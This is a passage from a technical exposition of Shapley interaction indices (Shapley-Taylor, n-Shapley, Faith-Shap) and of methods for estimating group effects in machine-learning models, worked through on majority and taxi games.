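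The expansion is borrowed from physics. Physicists often approximate a smooth function by its linear terms, then add quadratic and cubic terms until the result is accurate enough. This works well when the variables are small, since their products are smaller still. But a membership indicator is either 0 or 1, so the higher terms need not be smaller. In the majority game, the triple term is twice the size of a pair term. Whether order 2 or 3 is enough depends on the system and can't be inferred from the analogy with physics.

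Svitek and colleagues then ask which coefficients to use, and set four conditions:

- If adding a group of players never changes the worth of any coalition, adding it never changes the estimate either.
- Renumbering the players only renumbers the scores.
- The estimate for the sum of two games is the sum of the two estimates.
- The estimate is exact for every coalition with fewer than k members.

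They claim that exactly one set of coefficients meets these conditions. Their proof leads to the following scores, where w(T) is the joint-effect term of T and C(|T|, k) is the number of k-member groups inside T:

score(U) = w(U), if U has fewer than k members

score(U) = Σ over all groups T that contain U of w(T) / C(|T|, k), if U has exactly k members

At order k, each group of up to k members keeps its own joint-effect term, and the term of any larger group is split equally among the k-member groups inside it. At order 1, this gives the Shapley value. At order 2 in the majority game, each pair gets its own term of 1 plus a third of the triple's term of −2, for a total of 1/3.

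The published formula is different and contains two errors. It divides each term by the size of its group, which the proof does not call for, and its sum over large groups uses the joint-effect term of the small group U where the proof needs that of the large group T. As printed, it gives each pair in the majority game 2/3, although the paper's worked example has the correct 1/3. The order-3 example also wrongly describes the majority game as m1·m2·m3, which is 0 for every pair. It should read m1·m2 + m1·m3 + m2·m3 − 2·m1·m2·m3.

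The four conditions do not make the formula unique, which is a more serious problem than these misprints. At order 1, doubling every Shapley value still satisfies all four. The proof avoids the problem by assuming that the scores of an all-or-nothing game add up to 1. This is the efficiency axiom, which the list omits. With efficiency as a fifth condition, the result holds.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

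The repaired rule was not new. It is the Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. They define it through random orders of arrival, as Shapley did for single players. For two players i and j, the definition needs a measure of how they interact when a coalition S is already present:

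Δij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

A positive Δij(S) means that players i and j each add more when the other is present. When S is empty, Δij(S) is the pair's joint-effect term. For a larger group, Δ is the same alternating sum that defines w, but with the players in S always present.

At order 2, each player's score is their worth alone. A pair's score is the average of Δij(S) over all arrival orders, where S is the set of players who arrive before both members of the pair. In the majority game, voters 1 and 2 have an interaction of 1 if voter 3 is absent, since they reach a majority together but not separately. If voter 3 is present, the interaction is −1, because either of them would complete a majority with voter 3. Voter 3 comes before both in a third of the orders, so the pair scores 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3.

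Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that only their index satisfies efficiency, symmetry, linearity, a null-player condition and a new axiom called interaction distribution. Under this axiom, in an all-or-nothing game for a group T, a smaller group inside T must score 0 unless it has exactly k members. This is meant to keep the effects of large groups out of the scores of small ones. Given the other axioms, interaction distribution is equivalent to requiring that the estimate be exact for coalitions with fewer than k members. Both proofs end by using symmetry and efficiency to show that each k-member group inside T gets 1/C(|T|, k).

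### What the usual axioms leave open

The four standard axioms determine the Shapley value for single players, but they no longer determine the scores once pairs are scored too. In the three-player all-or-nothing game, symmetry gives each player the same score a and each pair the same score b, and efficiency requires that 3a + 3b = 1. No other axiom applies, so the analyst can choose a = 0 and b = 1/3, a = 1/3 and b = 0, or a = −1/6 and b = 1/2. Each new index adds a requirement that picks one of these solutions.

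The oldest is the Shapley interaction index, which the game theorists Grabisch and Roubens introduced in its general form in 1999. It gives a group T the score

I(T) = Σ over coalitions S that contain no member of T of [ |S|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |T| + 1)! ] × Δ_T(S)

For a single player, I(T) is the Shapley value. For a pair, it is the average interaction between the two players in the presence of those who come before them, taken over all orders, equally weighted, in which the pair counts as one player. For any group T, I(T) is the sum of the joint effects w(R), each divided by |R| − |T| + 1, over all groups R that contain T.

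The extra requirement here is the recursive axiom, under which a pair's score is one member's Shapley value when the other member is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is absent. In the taxi game, rider 2 adds nothing to the fare if rider 3 is always in the cab. If rider 3 stays at home, riders 1 and 2 share a fare of 12 and rider 2's Shapley value is 9. Riders 2 and 3 therefore score 0 − 9 = −9 as a pair. This axiom sacrifices efficiency, which *InstaSHAP* describes as the main thing that Grabisch and Roubens removed to extend the Shapley value. The single scores already add up to the worth of the full group, and the pair scores are added to that total. In the taxi game, the single scores sum to 42 and the pair scores to −15, which gives 27.

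n-Shapley values repair this. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, start from the Shapley interaction index and take out whatever it counts twice. (The n in the name is the order, which is k here.) At order 2, the pairs keep their scores I({i, j}), and each player gives up half the score of every pair they belong to:

score(i) = φ(i) − 1/2 × Σ over all other players j of I({i, j})

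At any order, the formula is

score(U) = Σ over groups K outside U with at most k − |U| members of B(|K|) × I(U ∪ K)

The numbers B(0) = 1, B(1) = −1/2, B(2) = 1/6, B(3) = 0 and so on are the Bernoulli numbers. They appear because each group of k is counted once among the largest groups and again in the correction of every smaller group inside it, and these are the weights that make the corrections cancel. So the rule keeps the recursive axiom's scores for the largest groups and uses efficiency to determine the rest.

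Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, find both the recursive axiom and the interaction-distribution axiom less natural than Shapley's originals. They start from the fact that the Shapley scores are the best additive fit to the game, and ask for the best fit of order k. A Faith-Shap score is therefore a coefficient in a weighted regression on all coalitions at once, subject to the requirement that the estimate be exact for the full group. They don't have to choose the weights by hand. Among all regressions of this kind, only the one with the familiar Shapley weights gives scores that satisfy linearity, symmetry, the null-player axiom and efficiency. Its solution is

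score(U) = w(U) + (−1)^(k − |U|) × [ |U| / (k + |U|) ] × C(k, |U|) × Σ over T of [ C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |U|) ] × w(T)

where T runs over the groups that contain U and have more than k members.

This formula looks forbidding, but it has the same structure as the other two efficient rules. Shapley-Taylor, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap all leave the joint-effect terms of groups with up to k members where they are. They differ only in where they put the terms of larger groups, for which order k has no room. At order 2, a joint effect of 1 among t players goes to its members and to the pairs inside it as follows:

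| Rule | To each member | To each pair | Members and pairs, t = 3 | Members and pairs, t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 / [t(t − 1)] | 0 and 1/3 | 0 and 0.02 |
| n-Shapley | 1/t − 1/2 | 1 / (t − 1) | −1/6 and 1/2 | −0.40 and 0.11 |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2) / [t(t + 1)] | 6 / [t(t + 1)] | −1/6 and 1/2 | −0.15 and 0.05 |

If a game has no joint effects beyond order k, the three rules agree and describe the game exactly, because there is nothing to redistribute. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this for models that are sums of functions of at most k inputs each, provided that the method of filling in absent inputs does not create further joint effects. Any gap between the rules comes entirely from groups too large to have their own score, so a wide gap is a good reason to try a higher order.

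### The running games at order 2

In a three-player game, the only term to redistribute is the full group's, which is −2 in the majority game and 6 in the taxi game. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a third of this term, while the other two efficient rules give each pair half of it and each player minus one sixth.

| Rule | Majority: each player | Majority: each pair | Taxi: riders 1, 2, 3 | Taxi: pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
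|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 6, 12, 42 | −4, −4, −10 |
| n-Shapley, Faith-Shap | 1/3 | 0 | 5, 11, 41 | −3, −3, −9 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 0 | 2, 5, 35 | −3, −3, −9 |

For the taxi, the first two rows are almost the same, and both make sense because each rider starts from roughly their solo fare and each pair gets a discount for sharing. With the Shapley values alone, the squared errors in the estimates for the six coalitions of one or two riders add up to 168. Adding pair scores reduces this to 12 under Shapley-Taylor and to 6 under the other two efficient rules.

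In the majority game, pair scores bring no improvement. In any formula without a triple term, the estimates for the three pairs minus the estimates for the three single players must equal the estimate for the full group. The true worths of the pairs and single players give 3 − 0 = 3, but the full group is worth 1. If the estimate for the full group has to be exact, the estimates for the smaller coalitions must be off by a total of 2. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single players, so all of the error falls on the pairs, each of which is estimated at 1/3 instead of 1. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley spread the error evenly, with an estimate of 1/3 for each single player and 2/3 for each pair.

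Those last estimates are the same as those from the plain Shapley values. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that explains why. Moving from order 1 to order 2 of the n-Shapley values subtracts from a coalition's estimate half the total score of all pairs with one member inside the coalition and one outside. In the majority game these scores are 0, so the estimates stay the same. Shapley-Taylor fits worse than the Shapley values alone, with squared errors that add up to 1.33 instead of 0.67 and an R² of 0.11 instead of 0.56. A higher order can therefore make the fit worse under some rules, but never under Faith-Shap, as measured by its own weighted error, because the regression could always set the new scores to 0.

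### Small coalitions against all coalitions

The rules give different results because they average the same interactions with different weights. Suppose that every player outside the pair is present with probability t, independently of the others. The pair's expected interaction then depends on t. For two voters in the majority game, the interaction is 1 if the third voter is absent and −1 if the third voter is present, so its expected value is 1 − 2t. Higher values of t correspond to larger coalitions.

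Each pair score at order 2 is a weighted average of this function over t from 0 to 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the Shapley-Taylor weight is 2(1 − t), which is highest at t = 0, when nobody else is present. The index gets its name because this is also the weight in the remainder term of a Taylor series around the empty coalition. According to Tsai and colleagues, the Shapley interaction index, and with it the n-Shapley value, weights all t equally, while Faith-Shap uses 6t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 1/2 and drops to 0 at both ends.

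The average of 1 − 2t is 1/3 under the first weighting and 0 under the other two. For riders 2 and 3 in the taxi game, the function is −12 + 6t, and the averages are −10, −9 and −9. In a three-player game the function is always a straight line, so all weightings symmetric about one half give the same average, which is why n-Shapley and Faith-Shap agree in both running examples.

They separate at four players. In the all-or-nothing game with four players, two of them interact only if both of the others are present, so the function is t². Each pair scores 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor, 3/10 under Faith-Shap and 1/3 as an n-Shapley value. The scores for single players are 0, −1/5 and −1/4. These give the following estimates:

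| Players present | Worth | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | n-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor is exact for the smallest coalitions but far off for coalitions of three players. Faith-Shap has the smallest total error under the Shapley weights, which it was designed to minimise. The n-Shapley estimates are also optimal in a sense. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that when there are at least four players, and coalitions of one player and of all but one player are weighted overwhelmingly more than the rest, the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index are the best fit to what the Shapley values leave unexplained. In the table, n-Shapley has a slightly smaller squared error than Faith-Shap over the eight coalitions of one or three players, and a larger one over the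 pairs. Fumagalli and colleagues conjecture a related result for order 3 and above, which their numerical checks support but they couldn't prove.

These differences can become large with more players. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people working on a task that nobody can do alone. In a team of two or more, each person adds 1, but friction between each pair subtracts 0.1, so a team of s people produces s − 0.1 × s(s − 1)/2. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each person a score of 0 and each pair a score of 0.1. Faith-Shap gives them 0.95 and −0.09, and n-Shapley values give them 0.5 and 0.

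| Team size | Output | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | n-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Faith-Shap comes close to the intended description, in which each person contributes 1 and each pair loses 0.1. Its only large error is for a person working alone, who produces nothing. Tsai and colleagues accept this error because they think a score should reflect larger teams as well. The Shapley-Taylor scores suggest that people help each other, but in every team of two or more they get in each other's way. If the loss rises to 0.2 per pair, the full group produces 0 and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0, although a team of five still produces 3.

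They chose this game to show their own index, Faith-Shap, at its best. The exception at the bottom damages the rival scores, but an analyst who cares about small coalitions would judge the indices differently. To decide whether two particular companies should merge, with no others involved, the analyst needs that pair's joint-effect term, which Faith-Shap obscures. Dhamdhere and colleagues make a similar point with a game in which each of three players produces 1 alone and all three together produce an extra c. Shapley-Taylor gives each player 1 and each pair c/3. The n-Shapley values are 1 − c/6 for each player and c/2 for each pair, so when c is above 6, each player has a negative score despite producing 1 alone. (Their paper puts the player's score at 1 − c/3, but the scores would then fail to add up to 3 + c.) This odd result appears because the pair scores are too high for coalitions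 of two, and lower single scores compensate.

Faith-Shap seems the natural choice for predicting the values of coalitions of all sizes, since it minimises the prediction error directly. Shapley-Taylor suits questions about what small groups do on their own. The case for n-Shapley values is mostly practical. Fumagalli and colleagues like that the underlying interaction index stays the same whatever the order, so an analyst can add a level without starting again, while Faith-Shap requires a new regression for each order k.

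### A pair score of zero

Two voters in the majority game need each other when the third voter is absent and can replace each other when the third voter is present. These effects cancel, so the pair scores 0 under every rule in the last section except Shapley-Taylor, even though the two voters interact. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the same happens in majority games of any size, and regard it as a serious flaw in the Shapley interaction index.

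The cancellation is not special to majorities. In any game whose players are all alike, the interaction of two players in the presence of s others is the contribution of the (s + 2)th player to arrive minus that of the (s + 1)th. The Shapley interaction index gives each s the same total weight. When the differences are added up, everything in the middle drops out, and what remains is

I({i, j}) = (contribution of the last player to arrive − contribution of the first) / (n − 1)

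If a vote among equals needs more than one vote but less than unanimity to pass, the first and last voters contribute 0, so the pair score is 0. The same formula explains the n-Shapley scores for the eleven workers. The first person produces nothing and the eleventh adds nothing, so the pair score is 0 and reflects none of the friction.

The sign of a pair score can depend on one unusual coalition. In another example from Tsai and colleagues, eleven members of a family can each take on a wind turbine. Building more turbines together earns a discount, which favours positive pair scores, but the family already owns one turbine, so a member who acts alone pays no building costs. The first member adds 3 to the family's revenue and the last adds about 1.8, which makes the Shapley interaction score (1.8 − 3) / 10 = −0.12. Shapley-Taylor gives −0.29 and Faith-Shap gives +0.07.

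A pair score can also be positive when the pair produces nothing on its own. In the three-player all-or-nothing game, any two players produce nothing without the third, yet each pair scores 1/3 or 1/2, depending on the rule. Like a Shapley value, a pair score is an average over coalitions and can hide opposite effects. To tell whether two players interact, an analyst has to look at Δij(S) for several coalitions S or move to a higher order. At order 3, all three efficient rules give the majority game its exact terms, which are 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple.

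Dhamdhere and colleagues call that −2 a "non-intuitive number". Such numbers are hard to interpret, and for larger majorities the interaction indices of big groups alternate in sign and grow very fast. But in the three-player case, −2 is the coefficient that makes the formula exact, and *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also produce the joint-effect terms once the order reaches the number of players. At that order, all the efficient rules give numbers that are hard to interpret.

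### Reading scores for groups

For many models, users can learn things from pair scores that they can't learn from single scores. Tsai and colleagues explained the predictions of a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In a review that begins "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored 0.818 towards a positive classification. Dhamdhere and colleagues found many substitutes in a model of house prices. When two inputs both pushed the predicted price below the average, the pair's score was usually positive, probably because the inputs were correlated and carried some of the same information.

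Fumagalli and colleagues describe a neural network that estimates the price of a house in San Francisco. The Shapley values credit both the house's latitude and its longitude with raising the price. At order 2, however, latitude's own score is almost zero and the pair gets most of the credit. This makes sense because a latitude alone describes a line across all of California, and it takes both coordinates to locate the city. But if the owner wants to know how much latitude matters, there is no longer a single answer. It could be latitude's own small score, or that score plus some or all of the pair's.

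Splitting each pair score equally between its two members gives one number per player again. Under all three efficient rules, that number is the Shapley value. In the taxi game, rider 1 gets 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 under Shapley-Taylor and 5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 2 under the other two. The split must return the Shapley value because the resulting scores still meet all four of Shapley's axioms. The extra terms can therefore show where a Shapley value comes from, but splitting them equally to rank the players gives the same ranking as the Shapley value.

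Bordt and von Luxburg use this fact in their charts. Each input has a bar whose segments add up to its Shapley value, with one colour for the input's own score and others for its shares of pair, triple and larger effects. The chart shows how much of a model consists of interactions, but not which inputs interact with which.

The number of scores grows quickly as larger groups are included. With 30 players, there are 465 scores at order 2 and 4,525 at order 3. So in large systems, analysts either sample coalitions or, as in *SPEX* (2025), search for the few terms that matter.

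The scores also depend on the order k, which the analyst chooses. When k goes from 2 to 3 in the majority game, the n-Shapley score of a pair rises from 0 to 1 and that of a player falls from 1/3 to 0. Under Shapley-Taylor, the score of a player stays at 0, but that of a pair rises from 1/3 to 1. An interaction score of 0.3 between two components therefore means little without the rule and order used to compute it.

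The order needed varies a good deal from model to model. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four kinds of classifier on four small datasets and measured the average size of the groups of inputs involved in each classifier's joint effects. An additive model, which sums functions of single inputs, needs no groups, and it performed fairly well. On the harder datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a case from the most similar cases in the training data, relied on very large groups and was often less accurate than the additive model. A table of pair scores would be a poor guide to that classifier, even though its method is simple.

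## Estimating group effects in large systems

With 100 players there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and more than 75 million groups of five. The 2^100 coalitions, about 10^30, are too many to measure. Even a small sample can take hours when each coalition's worth is slow to measure. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) switched off sets of attention heads (components that pass information between words) in a language model and tested the rest of the model on 120 exam questions. Each test took 1.7 seconds on a fast processor, so 5,000 coalitions took about two and a half hours.

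According to *SPEX*, the benchmarks in shapiq, a software library for interaction scores, stop at 20 players. Beyond roughly that size, an analyst has to make assumptions about unmeasured coalitions. Researchers have tried assuming that large groups have no joint effects, or that only a few effects matter. For some models, they can instead use what they know about how the model produces its output.

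### Leaving out the large groups

A game is k-additive if every joint-effect term for more than k players is zero. With 100 players, such a game has 5,050 unknown terms at k = 2 and 166,750 at k = 3. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, fit a game of this kind to a sample of coalitions and use its Shapley values as estimates for the real game. Their method, SVAkADD, works like this:

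1. Measure the empty and the full coalition.
2. Measure every coalition of one or two players, and every coalition that lacks only one or two.
3. Draw more coalitions at random, never the same one twice, until the budget runs out. The chance of drawing a coalition is proportional to its Shapley weight.
4. Find the k-additive game with the smallest weighted squared error on this sample, on the condition that the difference between the full and the empty coalition is exact.
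5. Read off that game's Shapley values.

The last step takes no calculation because the unknowns in the regression are scores of the Shapley interaction index, and the scores for single players are their Shapley values.

The real game doesn't have to be k-additive. Pelegrina and colleagues prove that if the sample contains every coalition, the method returns the exact Shapley values for k = 1, 2 and 3, however badly the fitted game matches the real one. They conjecture the same for higher k, and the argument behind the closest additive game covers every k. Moving a tiny amount from player i to player j leaves the fitted game k-additive, so the same balance condition holds for the weighted errors. This condition means that all players have the same Shapley value in the game formed by the errors. That value is 0 because the fitted game matches the real difference between the full and empty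 coalitions exactly. By linearity, the real and fitted games therefore have the same Shapley values.

The guarantee no longer holds when coalitions are missing, and Pelegrina and colleagues know of no error bound for any method that estimates Shapley values by regression on a sample. To see what can go wrong in the running games, suppose an analyst has measured every coalition except {1, 2} and fits the empty and full coalitions exactly.

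| Estimated Shapley values | Majority: players 1, 2, 3 | Taxi: riders 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive fit (k = 1) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.75, 3.75, 37.5 |
| Fit with pairs (k = 2) | 0, 0, 1 | 3, 6, 33 |
| Exact values | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2, 5, 35 |

The fit with pairs matches every measured coalition exactly in both games, but it has no triple term, so it assigns the triple's effect to the one unmeasured pair. In the taxi game this does little harm, and the scores are slightly better than those of the additive fit. In the majority game it gives the pair {1, 2} a worth of −1 instead of 1, and player 3 gets all the credit.

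The choice of k therefore matters, and Pelegrina and colleagues suggest raising it until the fit stops improving much. But the fit to the sampled coalitions cannot get worse as k grows, and in the majority example it is perfect even though the scores are badly wrong. Checking the fit on coalitions the regression has not used would be safer.

Pelegrina and colleagues ran their main experiments on six games with 9 to 14 players, small enough to compute the exact values for comparison. In two games, the worth of a set of inputs is the performance of a random forest (a collection of decision trees) retrained on those inputs. In two others, it is a fixed model's output for a single case, and in the last two it is a measure of how strongly the inputs depend on each other. Orders 1 and 2 approached the exact values slowly, and order 3 did best overall. Order 3 was worse than some older estimators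 when there were very few measurements, but it usually did better than them with more. On the Titanic and breast-cancer data, Kernel SHAP did better than order 3 until the number of measurements was large. The researchers conclude that no method is best in every case.

These results don't carry over easily to large systems. At order 3, a game with 14 players has 469 unknowns, but one with 100 players has roughly 166,750, and the fit needs at least that many measurements to be unique. Order 2 would need only about 5,050, but it is one of the two orders that did poorly.

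This approach depends on large groups having little effect. Pelegrina and colleagues cite Bordt and von Luxburg as showing that such effects barely exist in explanations of single predictions, yet the nearest-neighbours classifier in that study relied on very large groups. Many small effects are harmless as long as they involve at most k players. But suppose ten of 100 components produce an extra 1 only when all ten work. The second step of SVAkADD would detect this, because removing any one of the ten from the full set loses the 1. The surrogate would then have to spread the effect over single players and small groups.

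### Searching for a few terms

SPEX does not limit group size in principle, but it assumes that only a few terms are large. It uses Fourier coefficients in place of joint-effect terms. The building block for a group T equals 1 if an even number of its members are present and −1 if an odd number are. The coefficient for T is the average, over all coalitions, of the coalition's worth times the block's value. The majority game has a constant of 1/2, a coefficient of −1/4 for each player, 0 for each pair and 1/4 for the triple.

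Fourier coefficients are a good choice when measurements are noisy because they average out the errors. A joint-effect term for ten players, by contrast, adds and subtracts 1,024 worths, along with the error in each. Simple formulas convert Fourier coefficients into Shapley values or any of the usual interaction scores.

To find the large coefficients without listing all groups, SPEX sorts the coefficients into 256 bins, in three different ways. It chooses the coalitions so that the measured worths reveal the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If a bin contains just one large coefficient, SPEX identifies its group by repeating the measurements with certain players switched between present and absent. The coefficient changes sign whenever its group contains an odd number of switched players, so each group produces its own pattern of signs. The switches follow an error-correcting code of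 the kind used in digital communication, and a standard decoder recovers the group even if noise has corrupted some of the signs. The algorithm then subtracts the coefficient, which may leave another bin with a single large one, and continues.

At this setting, an input of 100 words takes 31,488 model calls and one of 1,000 words takes 43,008. The researchers then predicted the model's output for 10,000 random coalitions per input and calculated R²:

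| Task and input length | SPEX | Best single-input scores | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| Questions about a passage, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |

The best single-input scores come from LIME or the Banzhaf value. A negative R² means the SHAP scores predicted worse than a constant guess at the average output. The comparison disadvantages SHAP, because the Shapley weights favour nearly empty and nearly full coalitions, while a random coalition contains about half the inputs. For the longest reviews, SPEX used only 82 terms on average, far fewer than the number of words. SPEX has less of an advantage on short inputs. For questions with 16 to 31 sentences, a regression on all groups of up to three reached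 an R² of 0.72, and SPEX reached 0.67.

One case suggests that the terms can also guide a change to the input. A small Llama model from 2024 was asked whether to pull a lever when a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, and it answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SHAP gave negative scores to words such as "pulling" and "lever" but positive scores to the words around them. SPEX gave individual negative scores to many words in the last sentence, a remark about not having stretched yet. Without that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single prompt.

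Tens of thousands of calls are still too many for a large model. ProxySPEX needs fewer because it assumes that when a large group has a term, its subsets have terms too. It measures random coalitions, trains boosted decision trees (a sequence of small trees, each correcting the ones before it) to predict their worths, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. It keeps the largest coefficients, and about 200 are usually enough. For 100 inputs, the budgets in the experiments come to 1,300 to 5,300 calls. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX achieves the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. Averaged across four datasets, its R² was about 15% to 25% higher, depending on the number of calls, than that of LASSO, a regression on single inputs that sets weak scores to zero. Counting all computing time, ProxySPEX was about three times faster than SPEX on a small text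 model and five times faster on CLIP.

To support the assumption, they ran SPEX on 20 examples from each of two tasks until R² passed 0.9. For each of the largest terms, they measured what share of the group's subsets with one member fewer also had large terms. The average was above 80%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because single players pass automatically when the constant is among the large terms. The three-player majority game scores 80% even though the coefficients of all three pairs are zero. They also found that nearly all the groups with large terms could be built up from the empty set, one member at a time in at least one order, with a large term at every step. The strictest measure, which requires all of a group's subsets to have large terms, fell somewhat as they counted more terms, but they still considered it strong support.

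However, nested Fourier terms don't imply nested joint effects. In the three-player all-or-nothing game, only the triple has a joint-effect term, even though all eight Fourier coefficients have size 1/8.

These assumptions can fail in different ways. In a team of 100 people with a little friction between every two of them, each sorting in SPEX would put about 19 of the 4,950 equal pair terms into each bin, and the decoder would have no single large term to find. An order-2 regression would describe the same team exactly. ProxySPEX has trouble with isolated Fourier terms. When Butler and colleagues simulated a game with ten random groups of five and no terms for their subsets, the boosted trees did poorly, because trees pick one input at a time and no input in such a game has an effect by itself.

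Both methods can miss the effect of a very large group with little reduction in R². In the example of the ten components, only one random coalition in 1,024 contains all ten, so a sample of 5,000 would include about five such coalitions. A formula that omits the effect would still predict the other coalitions well. But the full input always contains all ten components, so the effect is part of the prediction the user wants to understand. In the experiments, the SPEX decoder was also set up only for groups of at most about five.

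### Reading the effects from a decision tree

For decision trees, the analyst can calculate interactions exactly. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if an applicant passes a test on income and then a test on savings, and 0 otherwise. Half of the training cases that reach each test pass it. When an input is unknown, the usual method follows both branches and weights them by their share of the training cases. For an applicant who passes both tests, the expected output is 1/4 with neither input known, 1/2 with either one known, and 1 with both known. The pair's interaction is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4.

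Those worths come from a product: start at 1/4 and double it for each known input. Every leaf of every tree has such a product, with one factor for each input on the path to it. An input that the path never tests has a factor of 1 and changes nothing, so a group has no interaction in a leaf unless the path tests all its members. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, use this to compute interactions of any order in one pass through each tree. The running time of their algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, grows with

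number of leaves × depth × C(n − 1, s − 1)

for each prediction, where s is the size of the groups. With 100 inputs, the last factor is 99 for pairs and 4,851 for triples. The algorithm was about 10,000 times faster than the naive calculation on a credit dataset with 20 inputs, and no faster on a housing dataset with eight. For one applicant in the credit data, Muschalik and colleagues computed n-Shapley values up to order 7. The interactions had faded by order 5, and hardly anything remained at orders 6 and 7.

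Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) improve on these running times in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*. They compute the Shapley interaction index by averaging a group's expected interaction over t, the probability that each other player is present. For a tree, the expected interaction is a polynomial in t, so a weighted average of its values at a few well-chosen points gives the exact result. One point, t = 1/2, is enough for the running games. The interaction there is 1 − 2t = 0 for two voters and −12 + 6t = −9 for riders 2 and 3, the same scores as before. Wettenstein and colleagues use eight points, which is exact for pairs if no path tests more than 17 different inputs. For deeper trees, they found that the error was too small to show up in single-precision numbers.

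With a fixed number of points, the running time grows with the number of nodes × d^(s − 1), where d is the largest number of different inputs on any path. If a model has 100 inputs but no path tests more than ten, the factor for triples (s = 3) is 100, compared with 4,851 times the depth in TreeSHAP-IQ. On 12 benchmark models, computing pair scores was 4 to 58 times faster than with the older TreeSHAP method. Computing scores for larger groups was up to 1,200 times faster than with TreeSHAP-IQ. The developers of XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, have merged the code for ordinary processors.

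These scores are exact even when there are many small effects or one very large group, because the calculation includes every leaf. As with any other game, a table of pairs and triples can still summarise a large group's effect poorly. The scores also depend on how unknown inputs are treated. Wettenstein and colleagues point out that two trees with identical predictions can receive different scores, because the branch weights depend on how each tree arranges its splits. If the trees only approximate another model, as in ProxySPEX, the scores are exact for the trees but reflect any errors in the approximation.

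## Rescaling the outcome so that contributions add

Interaction scores leave the outcome as it is and describe it with more terms. The alternative is to keep one score per player and look for a scale on which those scores add up. Multiplication is the simplest case. Suppose an outcome starts at 1, one change doubles it and another triples it, so both together raise it to 6. The first change alone adds 1, the second alone adds 2, and the two together add 5. Their joint-effect term is therefore 2, and the Shapley value splits it equally, giving scores of 2 and 3.

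On a logarithmic scale, the two contributions add with no interaction left to split, because log 2 + log 3 = log 6. Dividing the gain of 5 in proportion to the logarithms gives shares of about 1.93 and 3.07.

The two answers are close here, but they can drift further apart. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, describe a firm that buys a good abroad. Its bill is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the bill rises from 4 to 90. The increase of 86 divides as follows:

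| | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 |
| In proportion to logarithms | 6.2 | 68.6 | 11.2 |

If the firm sets bonuses by these numbers, the department that negotiates prices will care which row it uses.

Both rows come from the same kind of calculation. Let the factors move gradually from their old values to their new ones, and credit each bit of growth in the outcome to the factor that caused it. The Aumann-Shapley method moves all the factors in a straight line. In the first example they are 1 + t and 1 + 2t as t goes from 0 to 1, and the credits are

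first factor: ∫ (1 + 2t) dt = 2

second factor: ∫ 2(1 + t) dt = 3

These are the Shapley values again. If the factors instead grow at constant percentage rates, as 2^t and 3^t, the same integrals give 1.93 and 3.07.

Sun and Sundararajan prove that, for products and sums of products, the straight path gives the only method that meets their five axioms. The constant-percentage path violates the axiom that moving a variable's zero point must not change the scores. That axiom is sensible for a temperature in Celsius, but a price has a real zero, so thinking in percentages seems just as natural for prices.

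### Games that become additive on another scale

A game is T-additive if there is an increasing function T, with T(0) = 0, and a number γ(i) for each player such that

T(v(S)) = Σ γ(i) over the members of S, for every coalition S

Each γ(i) is a score on the new scale. The corresponding amount on the original scale is β(i), defined by T(β(i)) = γ(i). In the multiplication example, T(x) = log(1 + x).

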